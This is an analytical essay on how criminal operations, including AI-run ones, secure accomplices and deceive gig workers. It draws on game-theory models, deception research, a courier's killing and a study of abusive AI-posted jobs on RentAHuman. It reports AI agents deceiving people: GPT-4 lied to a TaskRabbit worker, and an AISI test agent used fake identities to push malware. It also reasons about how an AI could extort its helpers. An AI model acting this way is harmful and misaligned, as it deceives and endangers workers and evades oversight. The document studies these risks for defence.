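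Compromising information can harm even the groups that use it successfully. In *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations*, Hübert and Little (2021) model a political leader who can threaten to release damaging material about a subordinate. The threat can make the subordinate's reports more honest, which benefits both. But the material may leak by accident, and an organisation known for such threats may suffer even if nothing leaks.

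### How secrets that bind a group also expose it

A group that binds its members with secrets has to decide who should hold them. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) models this choice. In each period, every member of a group of *N* decides whether to contribute to a common effort. Contributing lowers the contributor's payoff by *c* and raises every member's payoff, including the contributor's, by λ. Each member does best in any single period by not contributing, since *c* is larger than λ, but all of them are better off if everybody contributes than if nobody does, since λ*N* is larger than *c*.

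Each member can also give another member damaging information about himself, such as his identity or his whereabouts. Whoever holds the information can make him pay a cost *k* in any later period. Suppose that everyone contributes until somebody shirks, after which all contributions stop and the holder punishes the shirker in every period. Let δ be the weight a member gives to the next period compared with the present one. Under these rules he will contribute if

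δ ≥ (c − λ) / (λ(N − 1) + k).

For example, suppose a group has four members, with λ = 1 and *c* = 3. If nobody holds any information (so *k* drops out), a member contributes only if δ is at least 2/3. If somebody can impose a cost of 1 on him, a δ of 1/2 is enough. A member whose δ is 0.6 will therefore contribute only if he has given somebody that power over him.

The danger comes from the police. They detect member *i* directly with probability αᵢ in each period, and when they do, they also find everyone whose information he holds, everyone whose information those people hold, and so on. Each detected member pays a cost *b*. If *Vᵢ* is the set consisting of member *i* and all those who hold information about him, directly or through others, his chance of detection is

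1 − ∏(1 − αⱼ), taken over every member j in Vᵢ.

Ideally, everyone in the group would contribute and nobody would share secrets, but that is impossible when members are impatient. The group has to choose who confides in whom to gain the most cooperation while adding the least risk of detection.

Baccara and Bar-Isaac illustrate the choice with four people. The police detect A and B with probability 1/4 each, and C and D with probability β each, where β is at least 1/4. The group gains 1 for each member who confides in somebody and loses 2 for each member the police detect. Confiding in a second person adds no benefit.

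If A confides in B, A faces the added risk that the police will catch B in a period when they would not have caught A anyway. That costs the group 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8, which is less than the benefit of 1, and the same holds if B confides in A. The two safest members should therefore confide in each other. C and D can either confide in each other or confide in A or B. If C confides in D, the cost is 2β(1 − β). If C confides in A, he is in danger whenever the police catch A or B, because either one can lead the police to the other. The chance that the police catch at least one of them is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16, so the cost is 2 × 7/16 × (1 − β).

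| Chance that police detect C or D directly (β) | Cost per person if C and D confide in each other | Cost per person if they confide in A or B | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.61 | Two separate pairs |
| 7/16 (about 0.44) | 0.49 | 0.49 | Equal |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.35 | A and B as a hub |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 | A and B as a hub |

Up to β = 7/16, the best arrangement is two isolated pairs, because an arrest in one cannot expose the other. Above 7/16, confiding in C and D is dangerous, and the group does better with A and B as a hub. The hub knows about C and D, but they know nothing about the hub, so catching either of them leads the police to little else. Sharing information about C and D with the hub also does less harm as β approaches 1, because the police would probably have caught them anyway.

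The full model produces the same patterns. If the police are about equally likely to detect each member, the group should either share no information or share it only within pairs. If the chances differ widely, one or two of the safest members should act as a hub and hold information about the most exposed ones, while those in between may form pairs of their own. Baccara and Bar-Isaac compare the pairs with terrorist cells, and the hub with the "Cupola" that many writers have placed at the top of the Sicilian Mafia. These comparisons are suggestive, but Baccara and Bar-Isaac chose them to illustrate the theory and did not test it on a sample of groups.

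### How the police should divide their attention

Baccara and Bar-Isaac find that the police do best by watching every member equally if this deters the group from sharing anything. But if the group would respond by forming pairs, the police can reduce cooperation further by ignoring one member completely and watching the others equally.

A four-person example shows how this advice works. Suppose the police can spread a total detection probability of 1 over the group. If they give each member 1/4, the members form two pairs and all four contribute. If they ignore A and give the others 1/3 each, B, C and D can confide in A at no risk, but A will not confide in anyone. If he confided in B, the police could reach A by catching B, a loss of 2/3, and then reach C and D through A, a further loss of 8/9. The total loss of about 1.56 is more than the benefit of 1. Nobody therefore has a hold over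 A, so he stops contributing, which leaves three contributors instead of four.

On the same figures, the police would also catch fewer people. With two pairs, each of the four members has a 7/16 chance of detection, so the police detect an average of 1.75 people per period. With A as an untouched hub, the average is 1. The advice therefore suits an authority that, as the model assumes, cares only about reducing cooperation. A police force that also wants to arrest offenders and recover money might reasonably reject it.

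Baccara and Bar-Isaac also consider police who look for criminal activity, not for particular people, so that members who do more are easier to detect. If a member who contributes fully has a 1/4 chance of direct detection and one who does nothing has none, the best arrangement becomes a hub who takes no part in the crimes and holds information about the three members who do. In their working paper, they value this hierarchy at 3 and two pairs at 1/2, but they count the contributors' own risk of detection only for the pairs. If both totals include that risk, the hierarchy's value falls to 1.5, which is still higher than that of the pairs.

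These figures come from the 2006 working paper. The abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008), has the same trade-off and the same two structures, hierarchies and cells. It also lists the best detection strategies among the paper's topics, but it does not include the advice to leave one member alone, so that advice rests on the working paper.

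In a related paper, *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks*, Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) model a group's structure as depending on how much information the authorities can legally extract from a detainee.

In the models, the holder of a secret uses it only to make others do their share. A real holder could also use it to demand money, which is a serious danger for an accomplice. A member who confides in a hub therefore has to trust the hub not to extort them.

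### When an AI makes the promises

An AI has no relatives to offer as hostages. It also has no body, so it could hurt a traitor only by hiring someone else, who would be another accomplice who could talk. It can pay, offer more work, keep records and threaten to disclose them.

Prompt payment is probably the strongest of these. An accomplice who has been paid ten times has some reason to expect an eleventh payment. But he also has to guess how long the operation will last, since the company that supplies the AI model may close the account without warning. If he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of that each week, he is in the position of the man who does better to disappear with the €12,000. The AI also gains little from a long relationship with him if it can replace him within hours.

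Reputation is harder for an AI to establish because it can easily create new names. In the AI Security Institute's tests, the agent that pressed for approval of malicious code did so under several invented identities. An accomplice cannot easily tell whether the AI offering him work is the reliable employer others have described, and a name is no guarantee of fair treatment if the AI can abandon it without loss. An AI can keep a perfect record of which accomplices have cheated it, but that record does not protect accomplices from being cheated by the AI.

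Mutual incrimination fails for a similar reason. The accomplice gives the AI his name or account details by doing the job, but the AI has no liberty to lose, so it cannot put itself at comparable risk by revealing something in return. That leaves the one-sided arrangement that Gambetta and Przepiorka describe, which requires high rewards. If a human user is behind the AI, he could earn his accomplices' trust by offering secrets of his own, but he would then lose the anonymity that probably made the AI attractive as a go-between.

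The accomplice does have some hold over the operation, because he can give its accounts and messages to people who can shut it down. The strength of that hold depends on what the operation would lose. In the earlier example, the operation stood to lose €60,000 and the accomplice €20,000, and he could demand €20,000 for his silence. If the operation can instead start again the next day for €5,000, the formula gives −€7,500, and the AI can extort €7,500 from him. Accomplices are therefore a greater threat to an operation with large balances than to one that can easily start again, which may be able to extort them instead.

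An AI's threat to disclose may also be more believable than a human boss's. A boss who reports his accomplice gives the police reason to ask how he knew, and may go to prison with him. An AI that doesn't care about punishment would lose only what the investigation could take from the operation. The damage to reputation that Hübert and Little describe would hardly restrain it either, since it could discard a name that had become known for blackmail. The extortion campaign that Anthropic reported targeted outside organisations, so it shows that criminals can use AI to make threats, but not that such threats keep an operation's own helpers obedient.

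A threat to report the accomplice may not keep him loyal, for two reasons. The threat stops working once the AI carries it out, because he then has nothing left to protect by staying silent, and the police have his phone. It also depends on the authorities not discovering the crime by themselves, and an AI operation leaves records with banks, messaging services and the company that supplies the model. An accomplice who expects one of them to notice sooner or later gains little by obeying the AI to keep it quiet, and may prefer to go to the police first.

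In Baccara and Bar-Isaac's terms, an AI that deals separately with each accomplice is a hub. It can hold information about all of them while they know nothing about one another. In their model, this arrangement is best for the organization when the hub is much harder to detect than the other members. How hard an AI is to detect depends mostly on how closely the company supplying it watches its customers. If investigators find the hub, its records may lead them to every accomplice at once.

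Another model in the survey by Dziubiński and colleagues shows how much then depends on a single point. In Goyal and Vigier (2014), a designer builds a network and defends parts of it against an attacker, who can use any part he captures to attack the next. For large networks, the best design, or nearly the best, is a star with all the defences at its centre. If the two sides have equal resources, the attacker takes the centre, and with it the whole network, half the time. Two defended centres do no better, because an attacker who captures one can then attack the other. The whole network still falls half the time, and in another quarter of cases only half of it survives.

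Goyal and Vigier had computer networks in mind, and they assume that a connected network gains value faster than it gains members. Couriers who do separate errands may not add value in that way, so an operation that uses them would lose less by splitting into independent parts. But an AI operation naturally forms a star with the AI at its centre, even where that is not the best structure. Baccara and Bar-Isaac advise investigators to ignore one member because this induces a group of equals to form a hierarchy around him. An AI operation already has a centre, so investigators have little to gain by leaving it alone.

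### Helpers who act from conviction or attachment

Some accomplices help because they believe in the cause or feel attached to whoever is asking. It takes little to keep them loyal. A believer gets satisfaction from the work itself, which lowers his cost *c* in Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model. In the earlier example, reducing *c* from 3 to 2 lowers the δ required for him to contribute from 2/3 to 1/3, even if nobody holds information about him. The member with a δ of 0.6, who previously had to let somebody hold information about him, now contributes without doing so. A group of believers can therefore cooperate while sharing fewer secrets, so an arrest reveals less.

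A believer is also less likely to extort money, since he did not join for money. After an arrest, he may refuse a deal if he would see informing as a betrayal. Immordino and colleagues add this sense of betrayal to the prisoner's dilemma as a personal penalty for informing.

But his loyalty belongs to the cause. He may turn against an operation that departs from it, and higher pay will not bring him back. Ross lists moral outrage among the reasons for exposing a plot, and it seems more likely in someone who joined on principle than in someone who joined for €5,000. The believer may also do more than he was asked to, or talk about the cause to people he hopes to convert. A scheme run only for profit has no cause to offer believers. They are also harder to find than people who need money, so an operation that recruits only believers may have to reveal its purpose to many people who will say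 no.

Attachment to a person, or to something that seems to be one, is easier to produce, and it already leads some money mules to help a supposed romantic partner. An AI can give such a helper attention at any hour, so it may be able to sustain an attachment that would be too much work for a human fraudster. But the loyalty is fragile if it depends on a false identity, because a helper who learns that his partner never existed has a grievance and no more reason to stay silent. Someone who always knew he was talking to software would not have that shock, but he might still change his mind on learning what the software had asked of others.

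No one knows how often attached or convinced helpers would inform on an AI. The closest evidence is the relatively high number of informants from the close-knit 'Ndrangheta, which suggests that even strong ties may not keep a helper loyal after an arrest. Affection may stop him from going to the police unprompted but not from informing when he faces years in prison, especially if the AI he would betray cannot be imprisoned.

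## What deceived workers notice, and whether they report it

A deceived worker has less reason than an accomplice to keep quiet, but he will expose the operation only if three things happen. He has to notice that something is wrong, he has to tell somebody, and that person has to do something about it. Let *u* be the chance that he notices, *v* the chance that he reports what he has noticed, and *w* the chance that somebody acts on the report. The chance that he causes a discovery is then

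p = u × v × w.

Each chance depends on the step before it, so *v* is the share of suspicious workers who report, not the share of all workers.

A deceived worker can be unlikely to cause a discovery even when the chances of noticing something, reporting it and having the report acted on are not small individually. As an invented example, suppose that 30 per cent of workers notice something, 10 per cent of those report it, and somebody acts on 30 per cent of the reports. Each worker then has a 0.9 per cent chance of causing a discovery. If the workers are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a discovery is about 9 per cent in an operation with ten workers and about 60 per cent in an operation with a hundred. The earlier comparison of an accomplice with a deceived worker gave the worker a 10 per cent chance of causing a discovery. That would require each of the three chances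 to be about 46 per cent, or some to be higher to make up for the rest.

Doubling any one of the three chances doubles the result, but a chance of 5 per cent can double several times, while one of 60 per cent cannot double at all. Teaching workers to spot suspicious tasks therefore achieves little if almost none of them report what they spot.

### Why most people suspect nothing

Truth-default theory is the communication researcher Timothy Levine's explanation for why people so often miss lies. According to Levine (2014), people presume that what others tell them is basically honest. They usually believe it without weighing the evidence, and it doesn't occur to them that the other person might be lying. On his website, Levine recalls that he first saw this as lazy or flawed thinking but later saw it as useful, because communication needs it and most people are honest most of the time.

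Laboratory results help explain why trust is sensible. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 206 studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths. They were right 54 per cent of the time, recognising 61 per cent of the truths and 47 per cent of the lies. Suppose a worker judged online tasks equally well, and 10 out of 1,000 tasks were dishonest. He would suspect about 5 of the dishonest tasks and about 386 of the honest ones. Someone who lives on small jobs cannot afford to turn down that much honest work to avoid about five dishonest tasks.

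Even 47 per cent is probably far too high for ordinary work. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) points out that these experiments ask people to judge whether someone is lying, which prompts them to consider the possibility. Without such a prompt, truth-default theory predicts that people's success at catching lies as they hear them approaches zero, according to *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*.

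In the theory, a trigger breaks the default. Markowitz and colleagues define a trigger as anything that makes a person suspicious, or that moves a suspicious person to conclude that he is being deceived. A worker can become suspicious without ever reaching that conclusion. Typical triggers are a known motive to lie, a dishonest manner, a statement the listener already knows to be false, and a warning from somebody else. A worker who deals with a client only through an app can't observe the client's manner and seldom knows the client's motives, so he depends mostly on false statements and outside warnings.

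The psychologist Chris Street has proposed a rival theory, the adaptive lie detector account. Levine and Street compare the two theories in *Lie–truth judgments*. In Street's account, people always weigh whatever information they have, and when they know nothing about a particular statement, they rely on how common lies are in that kind of situation. If Street is right, workers on a platform with a reputation for scams should be somewhat less trusting of every task, whereas if Levine is right, the reputation may have little effect until something about a task brings it to mind. Under either theory, a worker who has heard nothing bad about the platform and sees nothing odd in the task will probably believe the client.

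The default also applies to AI output. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) extends the theory to dealings with AI, and begins with students who used references that an AI had made up.

### When people find out

People who discover a lie usually do so late. Junger and colleagues describe a study that asked people to recall a lie they had uncovered. Only 14.9 per cent had caught it when they heard it. About 81 per cent found out more than an hour later, 60 per cent more than a day later and 40 per cent more than a week later. They most often learned of the lie from a third party (32 per cent), followed by physical evidence (18 per cent) and an unprompted confession (8 per cent). The share of all lies that people catch immediately must be lower still, since people can't recall lies they never discovered.

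Many errands take less than an hour, so most workers who learn the truth will probably learn it after finishing the job. Their reports come too late to prevent that job, but may lead police to an account or an address.

Knowing the situation helps a person detect deception more than watching the speaker closely does. In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (2022), Levine advises interviewers to ignore a speaker's manner and compare what he says with what they know about the situation. An expert can recognize an account as absurd when a newcomer would find it plausible. Compartmentalization keeps knowledge of the situation from a deceived worker, but an experienced courier still has some advantage over a new one because he knows what an ordinary collection looks like.

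Junger and colleagues found similar evidence when they surveyed 2,864 people in the Netherlands and asked those who had avoided a fraud how they had done it. Of the 958 near victims, 69 per cent had recognised the fraud because they knew about frauds of that kind, about 28 per cent had noticed mistakes, and about 26 per cent had been distrustful. Knowing about fraud was associated with a lower chance of becoming a victim, while the other strategies, including searching for more information, were associated with a higher chance. This does not show that searching is harmful, because the people who search may be those whom the fraudster has already half convinced.

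Deceived workers are likely to do worse than these near victims, because they expect to receive money rather than pay it and so have less reason to look closely. They may also know less about the crime. The Independent reported a survey, probably several years old now, in which more than 70 per cent of UK consumers had never heard the term "money mule". The fraud-detection company BioCatch cites another in which 22 per cent of respondents did not know that acting as a mule was illegal. Mistakes in a message are also becoming a weaker clue. Junger and colleagues note that fraudsters' emails have improved, and AI can write fluently in most languages.

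The longer a deceived worker stays with an operation, the more likely he is to notice something wrong. If he has a 5 per cent chance of noticing something on each task, and the tasks are independent, he has a 64 per cent chance of noticing something at least once in twenty tasks. The real chance is probably lower, because a worker who has accepted an odd feature once may take it for granted afterwards. A long-serving worker still sees more of the scheme than someone who runs a single errand.

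### Crowd workers and tasks that looked harmful

Some of the most direct evidence on workers who become suspicious comes from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do very small tasks for small payments. *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2014) tested whether someone could hire workers there to steal information from another customer's task or spoil its results.

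The researchers posted two tasks under different customer names, each paying five cents. The first directed workers to the second and included instructions for it. The second involved typing the text shown in an image. Nobody was in danger because both tasks belonged to the researchers, but the workers could not have known that. The experiment had 1,140 participants, with at least 140 in each version.

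| What the first task asked workers to do in the second | Share who returned to complete the first task |
|---|---|
| Finish it and report back (the baseline) | 73.8% |
| Copy the details of an obviously fake credit card | 62.1% |
| Copy the details of a credit card that looked real | 32.8% |
| Give a particular, plausible reading of an unclear word | 75.0% |

Workers were about as willing to give the plausible reading as to do the baseline task. It is less clear whether they were less willing to copy the fake card, because the rate did not differ significantly from the baseline in the table but was significantly lower than a rate of 78 per cent in a second comparison. Far fewer workers were willing to copy the card that looked real. If nothing else differed between the two card tasks, about 47 per cent of the workers who would have copied the fake card refused to copy the real-looking one.

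That figure is only a rough guide to how many workers noticed a problem. Some who carried on may have realised that copying a stranger's card was wrong, so the true share could be above 47 per cent. Some who left may have done so for reasons other than suspicion. Lasecki and colleagues say that their results do not show why workers refused, and they leave the effect of higher pay to future research. Their workers could also see the sign of harm in the image itself. When an operation hides its purpose well, workers have no such sign, so the share who notice is likely to be much lower.

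In one version of the experiment on spoiling results, workers saw a clearly legible word, "length", and were told to type "sun" instead. Significantly fewer workers returned to complete this version than the baseline. Only 28 per cent of those who saw the word typed "sun", and the rest typed the correct word despite their instructions. They resisted the request, but not necessarily by alerting anyone. Workers were much easier to steer when the answer they were told to give was not obviously false. When the word was hard to read, "sun" was the most common answer among workers told to type it, although people without instructions most often read the word as "gun".

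All of these rates measure compliance, and a worker who walks away has not reported anything. Lasecki and colleagues describe a "beneficent" worker, who goes beyond the task and contacts the customer about a problem. They suggest that customers could ask workers to report problems and pay them for doing so. The return rates cannot show how many workers would report a problem without being asked.

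The same paper describes a privacy risk that can arise when individually harmless pieces of information are combined. Postcode, sex and date of birth each reveal little about a person, but together they identify 87 per cent of people in the United States. Lasecki and colleagues call this kind of attack "reconstruction", and its danger grows faster than the number of pieces. In the same way, ten workers who each know one odd detail may work out a scheme's secret purpose if they compare notes, although none could alone. Workers who never meet have few opportunities to compare notes, and the platform that employs them is usually better placed to see the pattern.

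### A worker who asked whether his client was a robot

A suspicious worker may ask the client for an explanation. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes a safety test in which the model contacted a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, apparently half in jest, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 denied it and claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker then solved the puzzle.

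In terms of Levine's theory, the worker had crossed the first threshold but not the second. A client who could not solve a simple visual puzzle was odd enough to prompt a question. Poor eyesight would account for that oddity, and the worker had no easy way to check the claim. He also put his question to the one party with the strongest reason to deceive him. This is not unusual. In the Dutch survey, 2.9 per cent of near victims contacted the fraudster to find out more, compared with 2.2 per cent who contacted their bank or card company and 0.2 per cent who contacted the police. (These people were seeking information, so the last figure is not a rate of reporting to the police.)

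One exchange set up by the testers cannot show how often workers accept such excuses. This worker also suspected only that his client was software, not that a crime was involved. That distinction matters more now than it did in 2023, because workers on RentAHuman already know that the client may be a machine, and learning that it is one would give them no reason to think the job illegal.

### Couriers and the killing of Loletha Hall

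A courier who collects money from a victim may meet the victim and learn what is really going on, an opportunity that an online worker lacks. People most often discovered lies through information from third parties. But the meeting can be dangerous, because the victim may mistake the courier for one of the criminals.

On 25 March 2024, callers told William Brock, 81, of South Charleston, Ohio, that a relative was in jail and demanded $12,000, according to ABC News' *What we know about the shooting of an Uber driver in Ohio*. While he was on the phone, Loletha Hall, a 61-year-old Uber driver, received a request through the app to collect a package from his house. The sheriff's office said that she did not know about the scam, was unarmed and made no threats or demands.

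Brock held Hall at gunpoint, demanded to know who the callers were, took her phone and refused to let her leave. He shot her when she tried to get back into her car, and twice more in the struggles that followed. She died. In January 2026 a jury convicted Brock of felony murder, felonious assault and kidnapping, among other charges. A judge sentenced him to 21 years to life, according to Court TV's *Man sentenced for killing Uber driver sent to his home by scammers* (2026).

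Hall appears to have had no reason for suspicion before she arrived. Delivery drivers routinely collect packages from strangers, and the request came through the app she normally used for work. She didn't know the callers' names, which protected them but also left her unable to answer the question Brock was asking her at gunpoint.

The psychologist Anthony Pratkanis told ABC News that fraudsters usually prefer to take money from a distance, by wire transfer, gift card or cryptocurrency. When somebody comes to the door, he said, the victim's anger can turn into action. FDIC-OIG's warning about couriers who collect cash and gold shows that fraudsters have sent people in person in cases other than Hall's. One killing doesn't show how often couriers are harmed, but the risk falls on workers who haven't agreed to take it.

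The shooting brought the police into contact with the scheme through Brock's own call to the emergency number, not through a report from the worker. A detective then spoke by phone to a man who claimed to be an officer, and the line went dead when she said that she really was one. In a later call she told him that the driver was in hospital, and he promised to be there in 20 minutes but never came. The Uber account used to order Hall's errand was also a lead. Fortune (2024) reported that Uber had banned the account and was helping investigators look into it.

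### Why a suspicious worker may say nothing

A worker who suspects a crime can weigh what a report might achieve against what it would cost him. Let *H* be the value he puts on stopping the harm, *Y* the pay he would lose, and *B* the cost of any trouble he expects for himself. If his only concern is to stop the harm, he will report when

w × H > Y + B.

Suppose he would pay €200 to stop the harm, thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody will act on his report, and expects to lose €40 in pay and suffer €50 worth of trouble. Reporting is worth €60 to him and costs €90, so he says nothing. He would report the harm if he expected only €10 worth of trouble, or if he thought the chance of action was 50 per cent. The second case shows that *v* depends on *w*, because people who expect nobody to act have less reason to report.

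Losing pay is the simplest reason a worker might not act on a suspicion. About a third of Lasecki's workers copied the details of a card that looked real, even for five cents. A worker who depends on a client for regular income has far more to lose. He may tell himself that his suspicion is probably wrong, and he may have good reason to think so, because such suspicions often are.

Deceived workers tend to discover the lie late, and their fear of blame grows with what they have already done. A money mule may have forwarded the money by the time he learns where it came from, so he would have to report his own actions. His legal responsibility depends largely on what he knew or suspected, but he may not know how the law would judge him. In a survey by the bank Virgin Money, 52 per cent of respondents did not realise that a money mule could face up to 14 years in prison. Campaigns that publicise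 the maximum sentence may deter people from becoming mules, but they could also frighten deceived workers who have just learned the truth. Campaigns could reduce that risk by also explaining how the authorities treat people who come forward.

The same survey asked people what they would do if they found they had unknowingly become a mule. Some 43 per cent said they would explain the situation to the police, and 20 per cent would seek legal advice. Another 15 per cent would want to report it but would not know whom to tell. The question was hypothetical, and the 43 per cent is probably optimistic, because people answering a survey have no client to lose and no forwarded money to explain.

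Reporting rates among fraud victims give some idea of the gap between intending to report and doing so. *Financial frauds' victim profiles in developing countries* brings together several estimates. In one study, almost 59 per cent of the victims interviewed had chosen not to report the fraud, and in the European Union, 41 per cent had told no one. Another estimate is that 10 per cent of victims report to the police, compared with 22 per cent of those who have faced several attempts. The estimates differ partly because telling a bank or a consumer organisation is not the same as telling the police. Reasons for silence include confusion, embarrassment and doubt about whether the event was a fraud.

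Workers probably report less often than victims, because a victim may hope to recover lost money, while a worker has usually been paid and may have to give the money back. But a worker may feel less ashamed of believing a client than a victim does of handing over his savings. Direct evidence about workers is harder to find. When the UK's Home Office commissioned the research company Ipsos UK to study money mules in 2024, it noted that in-depth research on the subject was limited. The resulting study, *Lived experiences of money muling*, included a survey of 208 people.

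Not knowing whom to tell may be a bigger obstacle for online workers than for mules, who can at least tell their bank. On Mechanical Turk, workers and customers deal with each other through the platform and know very little about each other. A worker who has only a customer name and a strange set of instructions may not know which country's police to call. If he raises the problem with the customer, as a conscientious worker normally would, he may be reporting it to whoever is running the operation.

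### Who acts on a report

A deceived worker can often report little more than an account name, an address or a request that seemed odd. He may not be able to name a victim or say which law anyone has broken. A police officer with a full caseload could reasonably set such a report aside, even though it might be valuable when combined with similar reports.

Institutions with much better information do not always pass it on either. BioCatch writes that banks closed about 200,000 mule accounts over 21 months but reported just over a third of them to the UK's National Fraud Database. BioCatch sells fraud detection, so it has an interest in making the gap look large, and banks may have good reasons for not reporting some accounts. Still, when a bank closes an account without adding it to a shared record, it blocks one route for the money, but other institutions learn little about the people behind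 the account.

Even if a platform bans a customer or a bank closes an account in response to a report, most of the operation can remain intact, and it can open another account. A report does the most good while the worker still has the package or the payment, because it may then prevent a loss.

### The maintainer who refused an agent's code

During the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) exercise in July 2026, a maintainer refused an agent's malicious code, and a member of the public also suspected it. According to AISI, that person opened the code in an isolated environment built for examining dangerous software. The agent briefly had access to that environment, according to AISI's technical report, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Checking the code therefore carried some risk. A user also warned publicly that the code contained malware. The agent denied it and used an invented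 identity to support the denial.

The first two steps worked well here. People noticed the problem, and at least one of them said so publicly. The third step partly worked, because the code did not get into the project. But AISI learned of the attack from its own monitoring, and only then notified GitHub, the website that hosted the project. The public warning helped protect the project but did not reveal who was running the agent. Such a warning may be enough to prevent a particular harm, but shutting down an operation takes more.

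AISI finds the result only partly reassuring. It says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The case is weak evidence about people who do odd jobs. A maintainer's role is to examine proposed changes and reject bad ones, so he begins with a question that most people never ask, according to truth-default theory. He can see all of the proposed code and has the expertise to understand it, while a courier may have only a sealed package and an address. He loses little by refusing and may protect his reputation, but a gig worker who refuses loses the fee. He also works in public, where strangers can warn him, whereas a gig worker usually receives instructions in private. And the agent was trying to get past the maintainer, not to hire him. The member of the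 public is a slightly better comparison because he had no duty to check, but he had the skill and equipment to examine suspicious code safely, and few people who accept an errand through an app have anything comparable.

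## What platforms and banks can see that no single worker can

In February 2026, jobs appeared on RentAHuman that involved phoning a public library, confirming its opening hours and sending the answer to a web address. Anyone who took one would have seen only a routine errand. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, RentAHuman had seven of these jobs, and its records showed that they had all come from software.

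Compartmentalization hides the rest of the scheme from a worker, but not from the platforms and banks that the scheme uses. A labour platform has to receive every posting before workers can see it, and a bank has to process every payment.

A platform can raise exposure sharply, but only if it responds to a discovery by looking through everything the client has posted. In the earlier example, ten deceived workers, each with a 10 per cent chance of revealing a twentieth of the scheme, contributed 0.05 to exposure in total. The chance that at least one of the ten causes a discovery is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If any discovery leads the platform to look through all the client's postings, and these cover half the scheme, exposure rises to about 0.33.

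Each firm still sees only part of an operation, with the labour platform seeing the tasks and the bank seeing the money. The company that supplies the AI model may see the plan, because the agent works it out in text that passes through the company's servers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) states that a team monitors for violations and may limit or end a customer's access.

### What clients wanted on RentAHuman

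For their RentAHuman study, independent researchers Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar downloaded all 303 job postings publicly visible on 20 February 2026, less than three weeks after the marketplace opened. One posting can have places for many workers, and a single social-media job could have 500. The 303 postings had 12,049 places in total.

Programs sent 99 of the postings directly to RentAHuman's servers. Of these, 47 used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI agents use outside services, and 52 used an ordinary programming interface. The other 204 came through the website.

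Use of a programmatic channel does not prove that an AI decided to hire anyone, since a person can write a short script that posts jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar looked for further signs of automation. The median gap between programmatic postings was 4 minutes, compared with 34 minutes on the website. One account posted 20 jobs under three different names, with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some postings gave an address for results that works only from the poster's own computer, a mistake that a program is more likely to make than a person. These signs are good evidence of software, but they do not show whether it was a simple script or an autonomous agent.

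Workers could not see any of this. RentAHuman labelled the poster "human" on 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 from programmatic channels.

The two researchers separately judged whether each posting was relevant to security. They report a Cohen's kappa (κ) of 0.86, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

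where pₒ is the share of postings on which the coders agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. The paper also reports 24 disagreements, which does not fit. With 24 disagreements over 303 postings, pₒ is 92 per cent and κ cannot exceed about 0.84. If each coder flagged about 17 per cent of the postings, κ would be about 0.72. That is still fairly good agreement.

They then sorted the abusive postings into six classes.

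| Class of abuse | Postings | Median price per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential fraud | 8 | $13 | Creating email accounts in bulk |
| Identity impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as somebody else |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning the library |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Authentication circumvention | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time login codes |
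| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Registering with a cryptocurrency exchange through the poster's link |

The paper's abstract gives $25 per worker as the median price of abuse, but in the body $25 is the median for all jobs, including honest ones. Most of the abusive jobs cost less than that.

The largest class is also the most doubtful. Seven of its twelve postings are the calls to the library. In another, which both coders also marked as relevant to security, an agent called "Clawdia" asked somebody to meet a man at a door in Barcelona with a cold soft drink. Neither job is illegal. A more worrying posting in the class asked workers to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them. The six classes therefore count jobs that could serve an abusive purpose, and nobody established how many did. RentAHuman has the same difficulty, because it can see that one client wants seven people to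 phone a library but not the reason for the calls.

The paper's figures for how many jobs workers did are inconsistent. According to the text, workers had wholly or partly filled 295 of the 303 postings, but the status counts include only 85 that were assigned, completed or partly filled. The 295 is probably a count of filled places. That would be 2.4 per cent of the places on offer, but a table puts the rate at 0.8 per cent. The text also gives 50,953 applications, while the same table gives 29,953. At either rate, workers filled very few places, so the study is much better evidence of what clients wanted than of what workers did.

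### Seven screening rules

Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that RentAHuman moderated its postings. Jobs that openly asked for a hundred accounts with a shared password stayed up until they closed. To find out how much basic screening would have caught, the researchers wrote seven rules, each a keyword search or numerical threshold, and applied them to the 303 postings.

| What the rule looks for | Postings flagged | Of these, labelled abusive |
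|---|---|---|
| Requests to create accounts | 8 | 8 |
| Shared login details | 4 | 4 |
| Payment or contact outside the platform | 18 | 18 |
| Requests for login codes | 1 | 1 |
| Confidentiality or impersonation | 2 | 2 |
| Many places at low pay | 35 | 34 |
| Paid social-media follows | 5 | 5 |
| **Any of the seven** | **52** | **51** |

The rules produced only one false positive, but this may overstate their accuracy, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the postings and then tested them on the same postings. The researchers present this order as a safeguard, and it did stop the rules from influencing the first round of labels, but it also meant that they knew what the rules had to find. After the rules caught two postings that one coder had considered borderline, the researchers reviewed both and relabelled them as abusive. They also left obvious tests and spam out of the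 count of false positives.

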